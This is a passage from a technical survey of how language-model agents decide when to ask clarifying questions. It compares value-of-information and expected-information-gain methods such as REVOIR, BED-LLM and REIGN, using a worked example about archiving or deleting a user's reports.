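Comparing outcomes can lose information about how much better one is than another. In the earlier audit example, deleting the reports was worth 10 in the ordinary case and −400 if the user needed them for an audit, and archiving was always worth 6. If these utilities are replaced with ranks, deletion gets 3 in the ordinary case and 1 in the audit case, and archiving always gets 2. Deletion then has an expected value of $0.98\times3+0.02\times1=2.96$, which is higher than archiving's 2, so the agent deletes the reports, although archiving is much better under the original utilities.

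The Bradley–Terry model sets the distance between two outcomes' utilities by how consistently the language model prefers one to the other. If the language model always prefers archived reports to lost audit files, its choices don't show whether losing the files would be a nuisance or a disaster. *Utility Engineering* (2025) explains that preferences between guaranteed outcomes determine the order of their utilities but not the distances between them. Choices between gambles can show how much worse one outcome is than another. For instance, the language model could choose between archiving the reports for certain and a deletion with a 98% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of losing the audit files.

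Later work on comparisons and decision procedures has had mixed results. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tested a successor method on the same farming problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 72% accuracy, compared with 57% for a majority vote over repeated answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, both scored 55%. *PlanU* (2025) found that DeLLMa did well on block-stacking tasks that took two steps but did worse as the number of steps grew.

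*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. It also found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Consistent choices show that a model has a stable preference ordering, which is useful, but an agent needs the user's ordering.

### How accurate the scores are

Studies of language models as judges cover essays, code and chatbot answers more often than actions under competing interpretations, but they still indicate which errors to expect. Repeated scores for the same answer often differ. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. If an agent gives both archiving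 and deleting a 9, it has no reason to ask which one the user wants.

Language models' scores for helpfulness agree moderately with human ratings. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found correlations of 0.43 to 0.44 for general-purpose models, both small and large. Some models built for making decisions did slightly better, with correlations up to 0.50.

Even a judge that ranks answers well can be wrong about how much better one answer is than another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 models with human examiners on essays marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, which shrank the gap between them by 278 points. The models also differed in their overall scoring, from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below.

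If the judge scores every action too low by the same amount, the VOI stays the same, because it is a difference and the error cancels. But the VOI does change if the judge compresses the differences between actions. Halving all the differences in the reports example would lower the VOI from 2.0 to 1.0, and with a penalty of 1 the agent would no longer ask.

Designers can't fix this by multiplying every score by the same factor, because the error sometimes goes the other way. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found that a model and a human reader ranked pieces of code similarly, but the gap between the original and improved versions was 2.8 times larger in the model's scores than in the reader's. That comparison used one reader and 20 pairs, and either the reader or the model could have been wrong.

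Models also overestimate their own chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict, before starting, whether they would complete command-line tasks. Their average predictions exceeded their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found overconfidence when agents predicted the success of another agent built on the same model.

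Good estimates are not enough if the model does not act on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose which contracts to accept, and their choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates of success. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, models kept answering when they should have abstained. This is a reason to have a program do the averaging and choose the best action, as REVOIR and DeLLMa do, and to use the model only for the individual estimates.

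Keeping the estimates separate may help too. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' beliefs can change when the evidence stays fixed and only the utilities or the wording change, and that further training reduced this instability. A model shown how bad a deletion could be might therefore change its estimate of what the user meant, and the agent would then count the stakes twice.

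Recalibration could correct some of these errors. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the distribution of a judge's scores to that of human scores. For example, if a 9 is only an average score for the judge, the method replaces it with an average human score. This can undo compression but can't correct a wrong ranking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) calibrates an agent's confidence at each step against whether it completes the task. Both methods need records of human ratings or task outcomes, and disasters will be rare in those records.

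### Severe harms on a bounded scale

A scale from 0 to 10 can understate how bad a disaster is. Suppose the scorer in the audit example gives losing the audit files a 0 instead of −400 and leaves the other utilities unchanged. Deletion then appears to be worth $0.98\times10=9.8$, while archiving is still worth 6. Asking whether there is an audit seems to be worth only 0.12, down from 3.92. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent deletes the reports without asking, even though it has considered the audit and given it the correct probability.

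The scale could instead stretch from the worst outcome to the best. Losing the audit files would then be a 0, a successful deletion a 10, and archiving about 9.90. Deletion would have an expected score of 9.80, so archiving would correctly score higher. However, the scorer would have to distinguish 9.90 from 10 reliably, which it can't do when its scores vary by a whole point between runs.

The scorer may also overlook the harm. *IatroBench* (2026) measured harm from medical advice that leaves out something important. A structured evaluation found such harm in 551 replies, and the main judge, a Gemini Flash model, gave 477 of them a harm score of 0. Judges from different developers also differed in severity, even with the same instructions.

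Alternatively, the model can predict what will happen and the designer can supply the utility. For example, the model might predict that a file would be permanently lost, and the designer's table would assign that outcome a utility of −400. The designer can then set a large penalty without relying on the model to produce the score. But the model still has to predict the loss, and the designer has to anticipate that type of harm.

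### What a question costs

Dong and colleagues subtract the same penalty $c$ for every question. They varied $c$ from 0.01, where guessing the animal correctly is worth 100 questions, to 0.20, where it is worth five. They describe the constant penalty as a first approximation, because measuring mental effort is an open problem. A fifth question may be more annoying than the first, and a question about something the user has to look up takes more effort than one with an obvious answer.

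REVOIR uses word budgets to represent the effort of reading and writing. If the user writes $L_u$ words and the agent writes $L_a$, the cost is

$$C=\frac{\max(0,L_u-B_u)}{B_u}+\frac{\max(0,L_a-B_a)}{B_a}.$$

In the main experiments, $B_u$ is 50 words and $B_a$ is 100. A 75-word answer incurs a penalty of 0.5, and a 100-word answer a penalty of 1. The budgets apply to each message separately, so a series of short questions and answers incurs no penalty, and the agent will ask whenever the estimated gain is above zero, up to a limit of ten questions. On the household tasks, where the score also runs from 0 to 1, each question has a flat penalty of 0.0005.

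Neither method bases its costs on how users behave. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied how people make the same choice. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks are available. They could list everything, mention only one type of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu had four or eight drinks, and the customer was either more likely to want one type or equally likely to want either.

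With eight drinks, people asked for clarification more often when they were unsure of the preference. With four drinks, uncertainty did not clearly affect how often they asked, because they could list all of them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which equals the expected value of perfect information. In their model, the probability of asking is

$$P(\text{ask})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\text{expected regret}-c)}}.$$

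Here $c$ is the regret at which people ask half the time, and $\tau$ controls how sharply they respond to changes in regret. The fitted averages were $c=0.18$ and $\tau=3.6$. Listing eight drinks lost 0.32 of the value of a perfect answer, and listing four lost 0.11. Guessing the preferred type had a 49% chance of being wrong under high uncertainty and 17% under low uncertainty. The expected regret is the smaller of the two losses, because people can choose the better option. Putting these averages into the formula gives a 62% chance of asking with a long menu and high uncertainty, and 44% to 49% in the other three conditions. An agent that follows the VOI rule exactly would switch abruptly from never asking to always asking.

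The second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and varied the number of cabinets. It also varied the harm from a mistake, from minor mistakes, such as opening the wrong cabinet, to serious ones, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask or act on a scale from 0 to 100. Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and more uncertainty did not raise it further. More serious consequences raised it by only about 4 points.

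In the experiments, people responded to both uncertainty and stakes, though their response to stakes was weaker than a designer might want from an agent. The experiments measured the choices of people asking questions in imagined situations. They did not vary how burdensome asking was or measure how much people mind answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that there is no obvious common unit for comparing wasted time with an irreversible mistake.

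### Putting value and cost on the same scale

The agent needs a common unit anyway, because it subtracts the penalty from the VOI. In the reports example, the question about keeping reports has a VOI of 2.0 and a penalty of 1. The table shows what happens if the designer multiplies every utility by the same factor but keeps the penalty the same.

| Factor | VOI | Net VOI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
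| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Archive without asking |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Archive without asking |

Archiving is the best immediate action in every row, and the ranking of questions before subtracting costs would also stay the same. Only whether the agent asks changes. The last row corresponds to dividing scores out of 10 by 10, a common programming step. If the designer forgets to divide the penalty too, the agent stops asking.

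REVOIR's scores and costs both use a scale from 0 to 1, but equal amounts of each don't necessarily matter equally to the user. The evaluation judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.62 when it saw the correct answer and put it in its own words. That difference of about 0.12 equals the cost of six extra words from the user once the 50-word budget is used up, but few users would consider the two equally important.

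Scoring each request on its own scale removes differences in stakes between requests. Choosing the right colour for a chart can earn a 10, and so can preserving the only copy of a contract. If a wrong choice gets a 0 in both cases, the agent will put the same effort into clarifying each request. Dong and colleagues avoid this by making a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal, but an agent that handles arbitrary requests would have to estimate that ratio.

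Time can sometimes serve as the common unit. Suppose archiving reports the user wanted deleted means four minutes of extra work later, and reading and answering a question takes one minute. If one point of utility represents one minute, the loss from archiving is 4 points and the penalty for asking is 1, as in the example. For results that are hard to express in minutes, the designer could include the question in the comparisons by having users choose between getting the right result after answering a question and getting a slightly worse result without one.

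### Acting first and letting the user correct the result

REVOIR includes the chance of a later correction in the value of acting. Let $R(a)$ be the average score of action $a$ minus the cost of reading it. For each interpretation $\theta_n$, the agent simulates a correction with cost $C_n$, revises its belief, and estimates the value $R_n$ of a second attempt. It then calculates

$$Q(a)\approx R(a)+\Big(1-\max_n w_n\Big)\sum_n w_n\,(R_n-C_n).$$

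The term in large brackets is the estimated chance that the user will correct the result. In principle, this chance depends on what the user meant and what the agent did, so the agent would have to simulate the user's reaction many times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid those simulations by setting the chance to one minus the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.9, the estimated chance of a correction is 10%, whatever action the agent takes. They also assume that any answer the user rejects has a score close to 0.

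In the reports example with easy corrections, archiving at once was worth 9.4 and asking first 8.9. Under the shortcut, an accepted result counts as 10 and a rejected one as 0 until the user corrects it. As before, each question or correction subtracts 1, and the second attempt is worth 10. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the estimated chance of a correction is 0.5. The estimated value is $4+0.5\times9=8.5$ for archiving and $5+0.5\times9=9.5$ for deleting everything. The last column of the table assumes that the user can undo archiving but cannot recover deleted files.

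| Option | Value with the shortcut | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Archive now | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Ask about keeping reports, then act | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Delete everything now | 9.5 | −5.0 |

The shortcut reverses the correct order. It undervalues archiving because archiving is not the most likely interpretation. The user would correct it 60% of the time, but the formula assumes only 50%. The error for deletion is much more serious, because the formula adds 4.5 for a second attempt even though no correction can bring the files back.

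This extra value grows as the agent becomes less certain. With five equally weighted interpretations, the estimated chance of a correction is 0.8, which would add 7.2 to the value of any action. That makes sense for a reversible action, because an uncertain agent is more likely to need correcting, but it also encourages the agent to take irreversible actions when it knows least about what the user wants.

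The shortcut did less harm in the experiments, where REVOIR asked fewer questions once users could correct it, because a wrong answer to a trivia question leaves nothing to undo. An agent that changes files or sends messages needs a separate estimate for each action. If $\rho(\theta,a)$ is the chance that a user who meant $\theta$ notices a problem with $a$ in time to fix it, the value of acting is

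$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[(1-\rho(\theta,a))\,U(\theta,a)+\rho(\theta,a)\,\big(F(\theta,a)-C\big)\Big],$$

where $F(\theta,a)$ is the value of the repaired result and $C$ is the cost of the correction. For a permanent deletion, $\rho$ is 0 and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, which gives −5.0. It can also be close to 0 for an action that is technically reversible. A user may not discover until the next audit that the reports are in the wrong folder, and by then the agent's backup may have expired.

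## Information gain as a cheaper substitute

Value scores add many model calls to a VOI estimate and are hard to check. Many systems skip them and ask the question that should most reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user means, regardless of what the agent would do with the answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this criterion, expected information gain (EIG), in 1956 as a way to choose experiments.

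### Two ways to calculate it

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. In bits, it is

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta).$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain, 1 when two interpretations are equally likely, and 2 when four are. The belief about the old reports (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) has an entropy of 1.36 bits. The EIG of a question is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall:

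$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(b)-\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,H(b_y).$$

If the agent asks "Do you need any of them kept?", a "no" makes it certain, so the entropy is 0. After a "yes", its belief is split 0.8 to 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Each answer has probability 0.5, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.36 bits and the EIG is 1 bit.

An agent can get the same number by measuring uncertainty about the answer instead of the interpretation:

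$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H\big(p(y\mid q,b)\big)-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,H\big(p(y\mid q,\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the user's answer. The sum is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent already knew what the user meant. If users always answer correctly, the question about keeping reports has a first term of 1 bit and a sum of 0. If they answer wrongly one time in ten, the sum rises to 0.47 bits and the EIG drops to 0.53.

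This version needs only the probability of each answer under each interpretation. The agent doesn't have to revise its belief for every possible answer, propose actions or score them. With five interpretations and five questions, it needs 25 sets of answer probabilities. REVOIR simulates 25 answers too, but also needs about 130 value scores.

Information gain saves computation only when the list of possible answers is short. With free-text replies, much of the entropy comes from the many ways to word the same reply, which makes both entropy terms in the information gain hard to estimate.

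### Why an uncertain answer is not enough

Using only the first term, which means asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict, can lead to a poor choice of question. The earlier example from Choudhury and colleagues, in which an agent tries to identify a famous person, shows why. The figures below are their illustrative values, in bits.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the agent knew the person | EIG |
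|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

An uncertainty of 0.97 bits means the answer would be "yes" for about 40% of the candidates. An agent that knew who the person was would typically be about 97% sure whether they were European, so it can learn a lot about who the person is from the answer. The answer to the question about metal is almost as hard to predict, but knowing who the person was would reduce that uncertainty by only 0.01 bits.

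The same problem arises with users' tastes. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking people about ice cream to find out which films they like. Their answers would vary widely without revealing anything about films.

Many earlier systems, such as *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, which plans several questions ahead, assume that an interpretation fully determines the answer. This makes the second term 0 for every question, so EIG reduces to the uncertainty about the answer. The assumption saves no model calls when the agent already has the answer probabilities, because both terms use them. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the second term from BED-LLM, its success rate fell for every model and topic.

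### How BED-LLM estimates information gain

BED-LLM keeps a list of equally weighted interpretations that are consistent with the user's earlier answers. For each candidate question, it estimates

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q)=H(\bar p)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\big(p(y\mid q,\theta_n)\big),\qquad \bar p(y)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y\mid q,\theta_n).$$

Suppose the probabilities of a "yes" under three interpretations are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. They average 0.65, which gives an uncertainty of 0.93 bits. The uncertainties under the separate interpretations average 0.41 bits, so the estimated EIG is 0.53 bits. With 15 interpretations and 15 questions, the agent needs 225 sets of answer probabilities each turn, one for each pairing of an interpretation with a question.

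Choudhury and colleagues advise against prompting the model directly for the user's likely answer and using that prediction in place of the average $\bar p$, because the two terms would no longer describe the same joint distribution. If the model directly predicted a "yes" with 95% probability in the example above, the first term would be 0.29 and the estimate would be −0.12, even though a true EIG can never be negative.

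BED-LLM draws an interpretation first and then predicts the answer because language models often overlook earlier answers. A model that reads "this user wants the old reports archived" will predict a "yes" when the user is asked whether any of them need to be kept. If it instead reads that the user answered "no", it may still propose "archive" as the interpretation. The combination of "archive" and "no" is therefore nearly impossible when the interpretation is drawn first and fairly likely when the answer is.

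An agent that starts with the interpretation only has to sample free text and can measure uncertainty over a few short answers. If it starts with the answer, it has to measure uncertainty over interpretations, which requires string probabilities and brings in the problems described earlier. Starting with the answer also makes the agent's current belief depend on which question it is considering, although a question nobody has asked yet can't affect what the user meant. Choudhury and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty in whichever space is simpler, so an agent that had to choose among three flights by asking open-ended questions might do better to start with the answer.

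The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions. Each topic had 100 targets, and the standard errors are at most 5 points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| EIG, starting with the answer | 70% | 55% | 26% |
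| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. Across the 18 combinations of model and topic in their main results, the average gain is about 40 points. Splitting the candidates as evenly as possible accounts for 25 of those points, since that method uses the same checked list. Allowing for uncertain answers adds the other 15.

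With Qwen2.5-72B, playing all the animal games took 26 minutes by direct prompting, two and a half hours by BED-LLM, and 41 hours by starting with the answer.

In the film task, the agent asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. The 200 test users were language models playing people whose tastes came from real film ratings, and they rated each recommendation from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve the ratings, as we would expect from the ice cream example.

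BED-LLM did less well when another team ran it. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, compared it with a model they had trained with EIG as part of the reward. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, BED-LLM beat the trained model at identifying plants but did much worse than even the plain model on animals. It also cost over 25 times as much to run as the trained model. Choudhury and colleagues had found large gains on animals with an even smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, so size alone doesn't explain the poor result on animals. The method may be sensitive to the choice of model or to implementation details.

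### Counting how the samples split

Kobalczyk and colleagues simplify the calculation in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They weight the sampled solutions equally and assume that each one has a single correct answer to any question. A question then sorts the $N$ solutions into groups. If $n_y$ of them lead to answer $y$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=\log_2 N-\sum_y \frac{n_y}{N}\log_2 n_y.$$

To calculate EIG, the agent only has to count how many of the sampled animals fit each answer. With 20 animals, a question that splits them 10–10 has an EIG of 1 bit, a 15–5 split 0.81 bits and a 19–1 split 0.29 bits. Questions with more possible answers can have a higher EIG, up to 4.3 bits for one that listed all 20 animals, but the user would have to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with a few answers that divide the solutions evenly.

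In their animal game, the model proposed five questions and the agent asked the one with the highest expected information gain. To check whether a sample of 20 animals was enough to rank the questions, they counted how many animals from a separate list of 500 still fitted the answers. Fewer remained than when the model chose the questions itself, so questions that split the small sample well also tended to split the larger list well.

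For coding requests, the questions are test cases. Given the list [3, 5, 5] and the item 5, the three programs in the earlier search function example return "true", the position 1, and the positions 1 and 2. The agent could ask whether the result should be 1, which separates one program from the other two and has an EIG of 0.92 bits. It could instead ask what the result should be, which separates all three and has an EIG of 1.58 bits. Running the programs supplies the answers, so the language model doesn't have to simulate them.

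After four questions, the model wrote correct programs more often if the agent had selected the test cases by expected information gain (EIG). Asking for the expected output worked better than asking for a yes or no. EIG helped more capable models less, because they wrote better questions without it.

Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its EIG minus a cost. They use the same cost for every question, so it never affects which one the agent picks. Their agent asks a fixed number of questions, and they leave deciding when to stop to future work.

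### Information gain in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Battleship in which better questions did not necessarily lead to better actions. A captain tries to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question of a partner who can see the whole board. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

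The captain's belief is a weighted sample of boards that fit what it has seen so far. A language model proposes up to ten questions and translates each one into a short program. Running the program on the sampled boards gives the probability $p$ that the true answer is "yes". If the partner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H_2\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_2(\varepsilon),$$

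where $H_2(x)$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $x$. With an error rate of 10%, no question can have an EIG above 0.53 bits. After an answer, the captain multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with it by 0.9 and that of every other board by 0.1. One wrong answer therefore can't eliminate the true board, as it can with BED-LLM's filter.

Selecting questions this way raised the average EIG by up to 0.227 bits per question, and the best result was 94.2% of the maximum. The share of Llama-4-Scout's questions that were redundant, meaning the captain could already work out the answer, fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

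Choosing questions by EIG barely improved the shots. Grand and colleagues measured them with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting many ship squares with few misses. The score rose by 0.021 for one of the weaker models and 0.026 for the other. The language models were still choosing the shots and made poor use of what they had learned. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78.

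To decide when to ask, the program takes the question with the highest EIG and estimates the captain's chance of a hit after the answer. It multiplies this chance by 0.95, a penalty for waiting, and asks if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and would have 45% after the answer, the captain asks, because $0.95\times0.45\approx0.43$, which is higher than 0.40.

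This rule uses EIG to select the question and a form of VOI to decide whether to ask it. It takes little compute because the program computes the value of only one question. But if the question with the highest EIG would not improve the next shot, the captain fires, even if another question on the list would have helped.

### Good probabilities still need a calculation

A model can give accurate probabilities without being good at choosing what to find out. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Ibis0, to estimate how likely biological hypotheses were to be true. Training made its probabilities well calibrated, meaning hypotheses it rated 70% likely were true about 70% of the time.

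For each hypothesis, the researchers then offered a choice of 16 experiments. In one version, a program used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate the EIG of every experiment, and a second trained model simulated the results. The first experiment the program chose reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis by 0.155 bits on average. Using results from the training data instead of simulated ones gave 0.131 bits. When the researchers simply prompted a model to pick an experiment, the reduction was at most 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when prompted this way, so its calibration helped only when a program calculated EIG.

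These figures may overstate the EIG method's performance, because Igoe and colleagues used a version of Ibis0 to measure the information gained by every method. When they measured how quickly belief in the correct conclusion grew, the EIG method did only slightly better than the prompted Claude Opus 5.

### Where information and value part

A question can be informative about the user's meaning and still be useless for choosing an action. Suppose each interpretation of the request about old reports also specifies whether they are finance or sales reports. The two types are equally likely whatever the user wants done, and the type doesn't affect the utility of any action. If the answers are reliable, four possible questions compare as follows.

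| Question | EIG (bits) | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need any of them kept? | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Are they finance or sales reports? | 1.00 | 0 |
| Do you want them archived? | 0.97 | 0 |
| Should I delete just the duplicates? | 0.47 | 0.6 |

An agent that uses EIG has no reason to prefer the first question to the second, although the answer to the second cannot change what it does. The agent should also archive whether the answer to "Do you want them archived?" is "yes" or "no", although that question seems more relevant. After a "no", archiving is worth 5.7 and deleting everything is worth 5.0, because the user might still want only the duplicates deleted. The question about duplicates provides half as much information as the one about archiving, but it is worth more because a "yes" changes the action.

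Differences in stakes can widen the gap. In the earlier audit example, asking whether there is an audit has a VOI of 3.92 but an EIG of only 0.14 bits. An agent that ranks questions by EIG would ask about finance or sales first.

Noise also affects the two measures differently. As shown earlier, the question about keeping reports is worth nothing once more than about 12% of answers are wrong, but at 15% it still has an EIG of 0.39 bits.

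EIG also depends on how much detail the interpretations contain. If they didn't mention the type of report, asking about it would have an EIG of 0. Once a language model adds that detail, the question seems as informative as the best one on the list, but its VOI stays at 0. Long descriptions of users can easily contain such details.

Finally, EIG provides no stopping rule. It is measured in bits, so the designer has to decide how many bits justify an interruption. No fixed value per bit works for the questions in the table, since one bit is worth 2.0 in the first row and nothing in the second.

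### Information gain as a special case of VOI

EIG is the VOI for a task in which the agent only has to report its belief. Suppose its action is to state a probability $r(\theta)$ for each interpretation, and its reward is $\log_2 r(\theta)$ for the true one. The best report is the agent's actual belief, with an expected reward of

$$V(b)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)=-H(b).$$

Putting this into the VOI formula gives

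$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\big(-H(b_y)\big)+H(b)=\mathrm{EIG}(q).$$

Under this reward, doubling the probability of the true interpretation always adds one bit, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. But the user benefits only when the information leads the agent to choose a better action.

EIG is therefore a reasonable substitute when identifying the interpretation is the task, as in 20 Questions. It can also work when each interpretation requires a different action and all mistakes are equally bad. In the reports example, suppose the right action is worth 1 and any other 0. The questions about keeping reports, archiving and duplicates then have VOIs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which roughly matches their order by EIG. The question about finance or sales still has a VOI of 0.

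For identification tasks, EIG can be a better guide than one-step VOI. With 20 equally likely animals, any yes/no question that divides them raises the chance of a correct guess from 5% to 10%, so a 10–10 split and a 19–1 split have the same one-step VOI. EIG is higher for the even split, which on average leaves fewer animals for later questions to separate.

### A comparison that changes only the objective

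Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this relationship to build REIGN, a version of REVOIR that maximizes EIG. The two agents use the same prompts to propose interpretations, write questions and simulate answers. REIGN replaces the value score with $1-H(b)/H_{\max}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the entropy when all interpretations have equal weight. This puts information on a scale from 0 to 1, so REIGN can subtract the same word-based costs that REVOIR does.

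They tested both agents on ambiguous trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, using seven settings of REVOIR's word budgets. The table shows results from four of these settings for conversations that ended with the agent's answer.

| Penalty-free words per message (agent / user) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: correctness | REIGN: questions | REIGN: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
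| 200 / 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.2 | 0.550 | 8.2 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

At their best settings, REVOIR scored 0.553 with 5.6 questions and REIGN scored 0.540 with 5.3. With larger budgets, REIGN asked roughly nine questions without becoming more correct. An extra detail about the user's meaning still reduces entropy even when it no longer improves the answer.

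REVOIR scored higher than REIGN on correctness at all seven settings, but only by an average of 0.015, and REIGN's own scores varied by about as much from one setting to another. Trivia also suits EIG fairly well, because no misunderstanding is disastrous. The difference in the number of questions is clearer. It also appeared with GPT-5.4-mini, where REIGN and an agent that asked until its entropy was low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

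When users could correct a wrong answer, REIGN's best score was 0.577, slightly higher than REVOIR's 0.569. Reaching that score took 6.9 answers to questions or corrections from users per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

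## Errors from small samples, noisy scores and a short horizon

An agent with plausible interpretations, sensible questions and a decent scorer can still miscalculate the VOI when it combines them. Some errors make it ask too often, and others make it act too soon. These errors add to the harm from interpretations the agent never listed.

### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

The VOI formula takes the highest value among the actions, and the agent then takes the highest VOI among the questions. Both steps favour estimates that are too high. Suppose archiving the old reports and deleting the duplicates are each worth exactly 7, and the agent's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher estimate then exceeds 7 by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the agent expects,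 on average, about 7.56 from an action worth 7.

The bias is largest when the decision is close. If one action is better by $2\sigma$, the bias falls to about $0.05\sigma$, because the errors rarely change which estimate is higher.

Choosing among questions adds a second bias. The highest of five estimates for equally good questions is too high by an average of 1.16 standard deviations. Suppose five questions about the reports each have a VOI of 0.6, the penalty for asking is 1, and the VOI estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent should act without asking, but the highest estimate averages 1.18 and exceeds the penalty about 70% of the time, which leads the agent to ask. With 15 equally good questions, the average excess rises to 1.74 standard deviations.

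An upward bias in the value of acting is often larger after the answer than before it, so subtracting one value from the other does not fully cancel the bias. Before the answer, the agent averages its scores over all the interpretations, so many of the errors cancel out. After the answer, fewer interpretations remain, so fewer errors cancel out.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely interpretations and two actions that are equally good under every one of them, so no question has any value. Each value score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over 16 interpretations reduces this to 0.5, and the higher of the two action values is too high by 0.28 on average. After an answer that leaves four interpretations, the standard deviation is 1 and the bias is 0.56. The agent therefore computes a VOI of 0.28 for this question, and 0.85 for one that would identify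 the interpretation exactly, although both have a true VOI of zero.

Noise can also make the agent underestimate a question's VOI. If two actions are nearly tied now and an answer would make one of them clearly best, the bias raises the estimated value of acting now but hardly affects the estimated value after the answer.

Sampling too few interpretations can have the same effect, even when the scores are exact. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely and a correct guess is worth 1, so perfect information is worth 0.5. An agent that draws two interpretations at random gets the same one twice half the time, and then computes a value of 0. Its estimates average 0.25 with two draws and 0.38 with ten. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2018) proves that the usual estimate of the value of perfect information is too low on average.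 For partial information, sampling inflates the estimates of both the value after the answer and the value of acting now. These biases don't cancel, and it is hard to tell in advance which is larger.

One remedy is for the agent to pick an action with one set of scores and estimate its value with a second, independent set. In the example with 16 interpretations, the estimated VOI then averages 0. The agent can also select the best question with one set and estimate that question's VOI with another. Using separate sets roughly doubles the number of scores.

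The second set of scores must have different errors from the first. REVOIR always takes the model's most probable output, so repeating a prompt would return the same score. The designer would have to reword the prompt or use another model, and any mistakes shared by both prompts or models would remain. REVOIR's question-answering version avoids the bias from choosing among actions because it considers only one answer at a time, but picking the best of five questions can still introduce bias.

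### What an accurate estimate costs

Health economists have estimated the value of information (VOI) by simulation for decades, mainly to decide whether a clinical trial is worth funding. Their standard method is nested Monte Carlo. An outer loop simulates possible trial results. For each result, an inner loop draws possible values of the unknown quantities, such as a drug's cure rate, from their distribution given that result, and finds the best treatment. For a language agent, the outer loop simulates the user's answers, and the inner loop covers the interpretations that remain plausible after each answer.

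The two loops make accuracy expensive. According to Hironaka and colleagues, getting the typical error down to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of simulations that grows in proportion to

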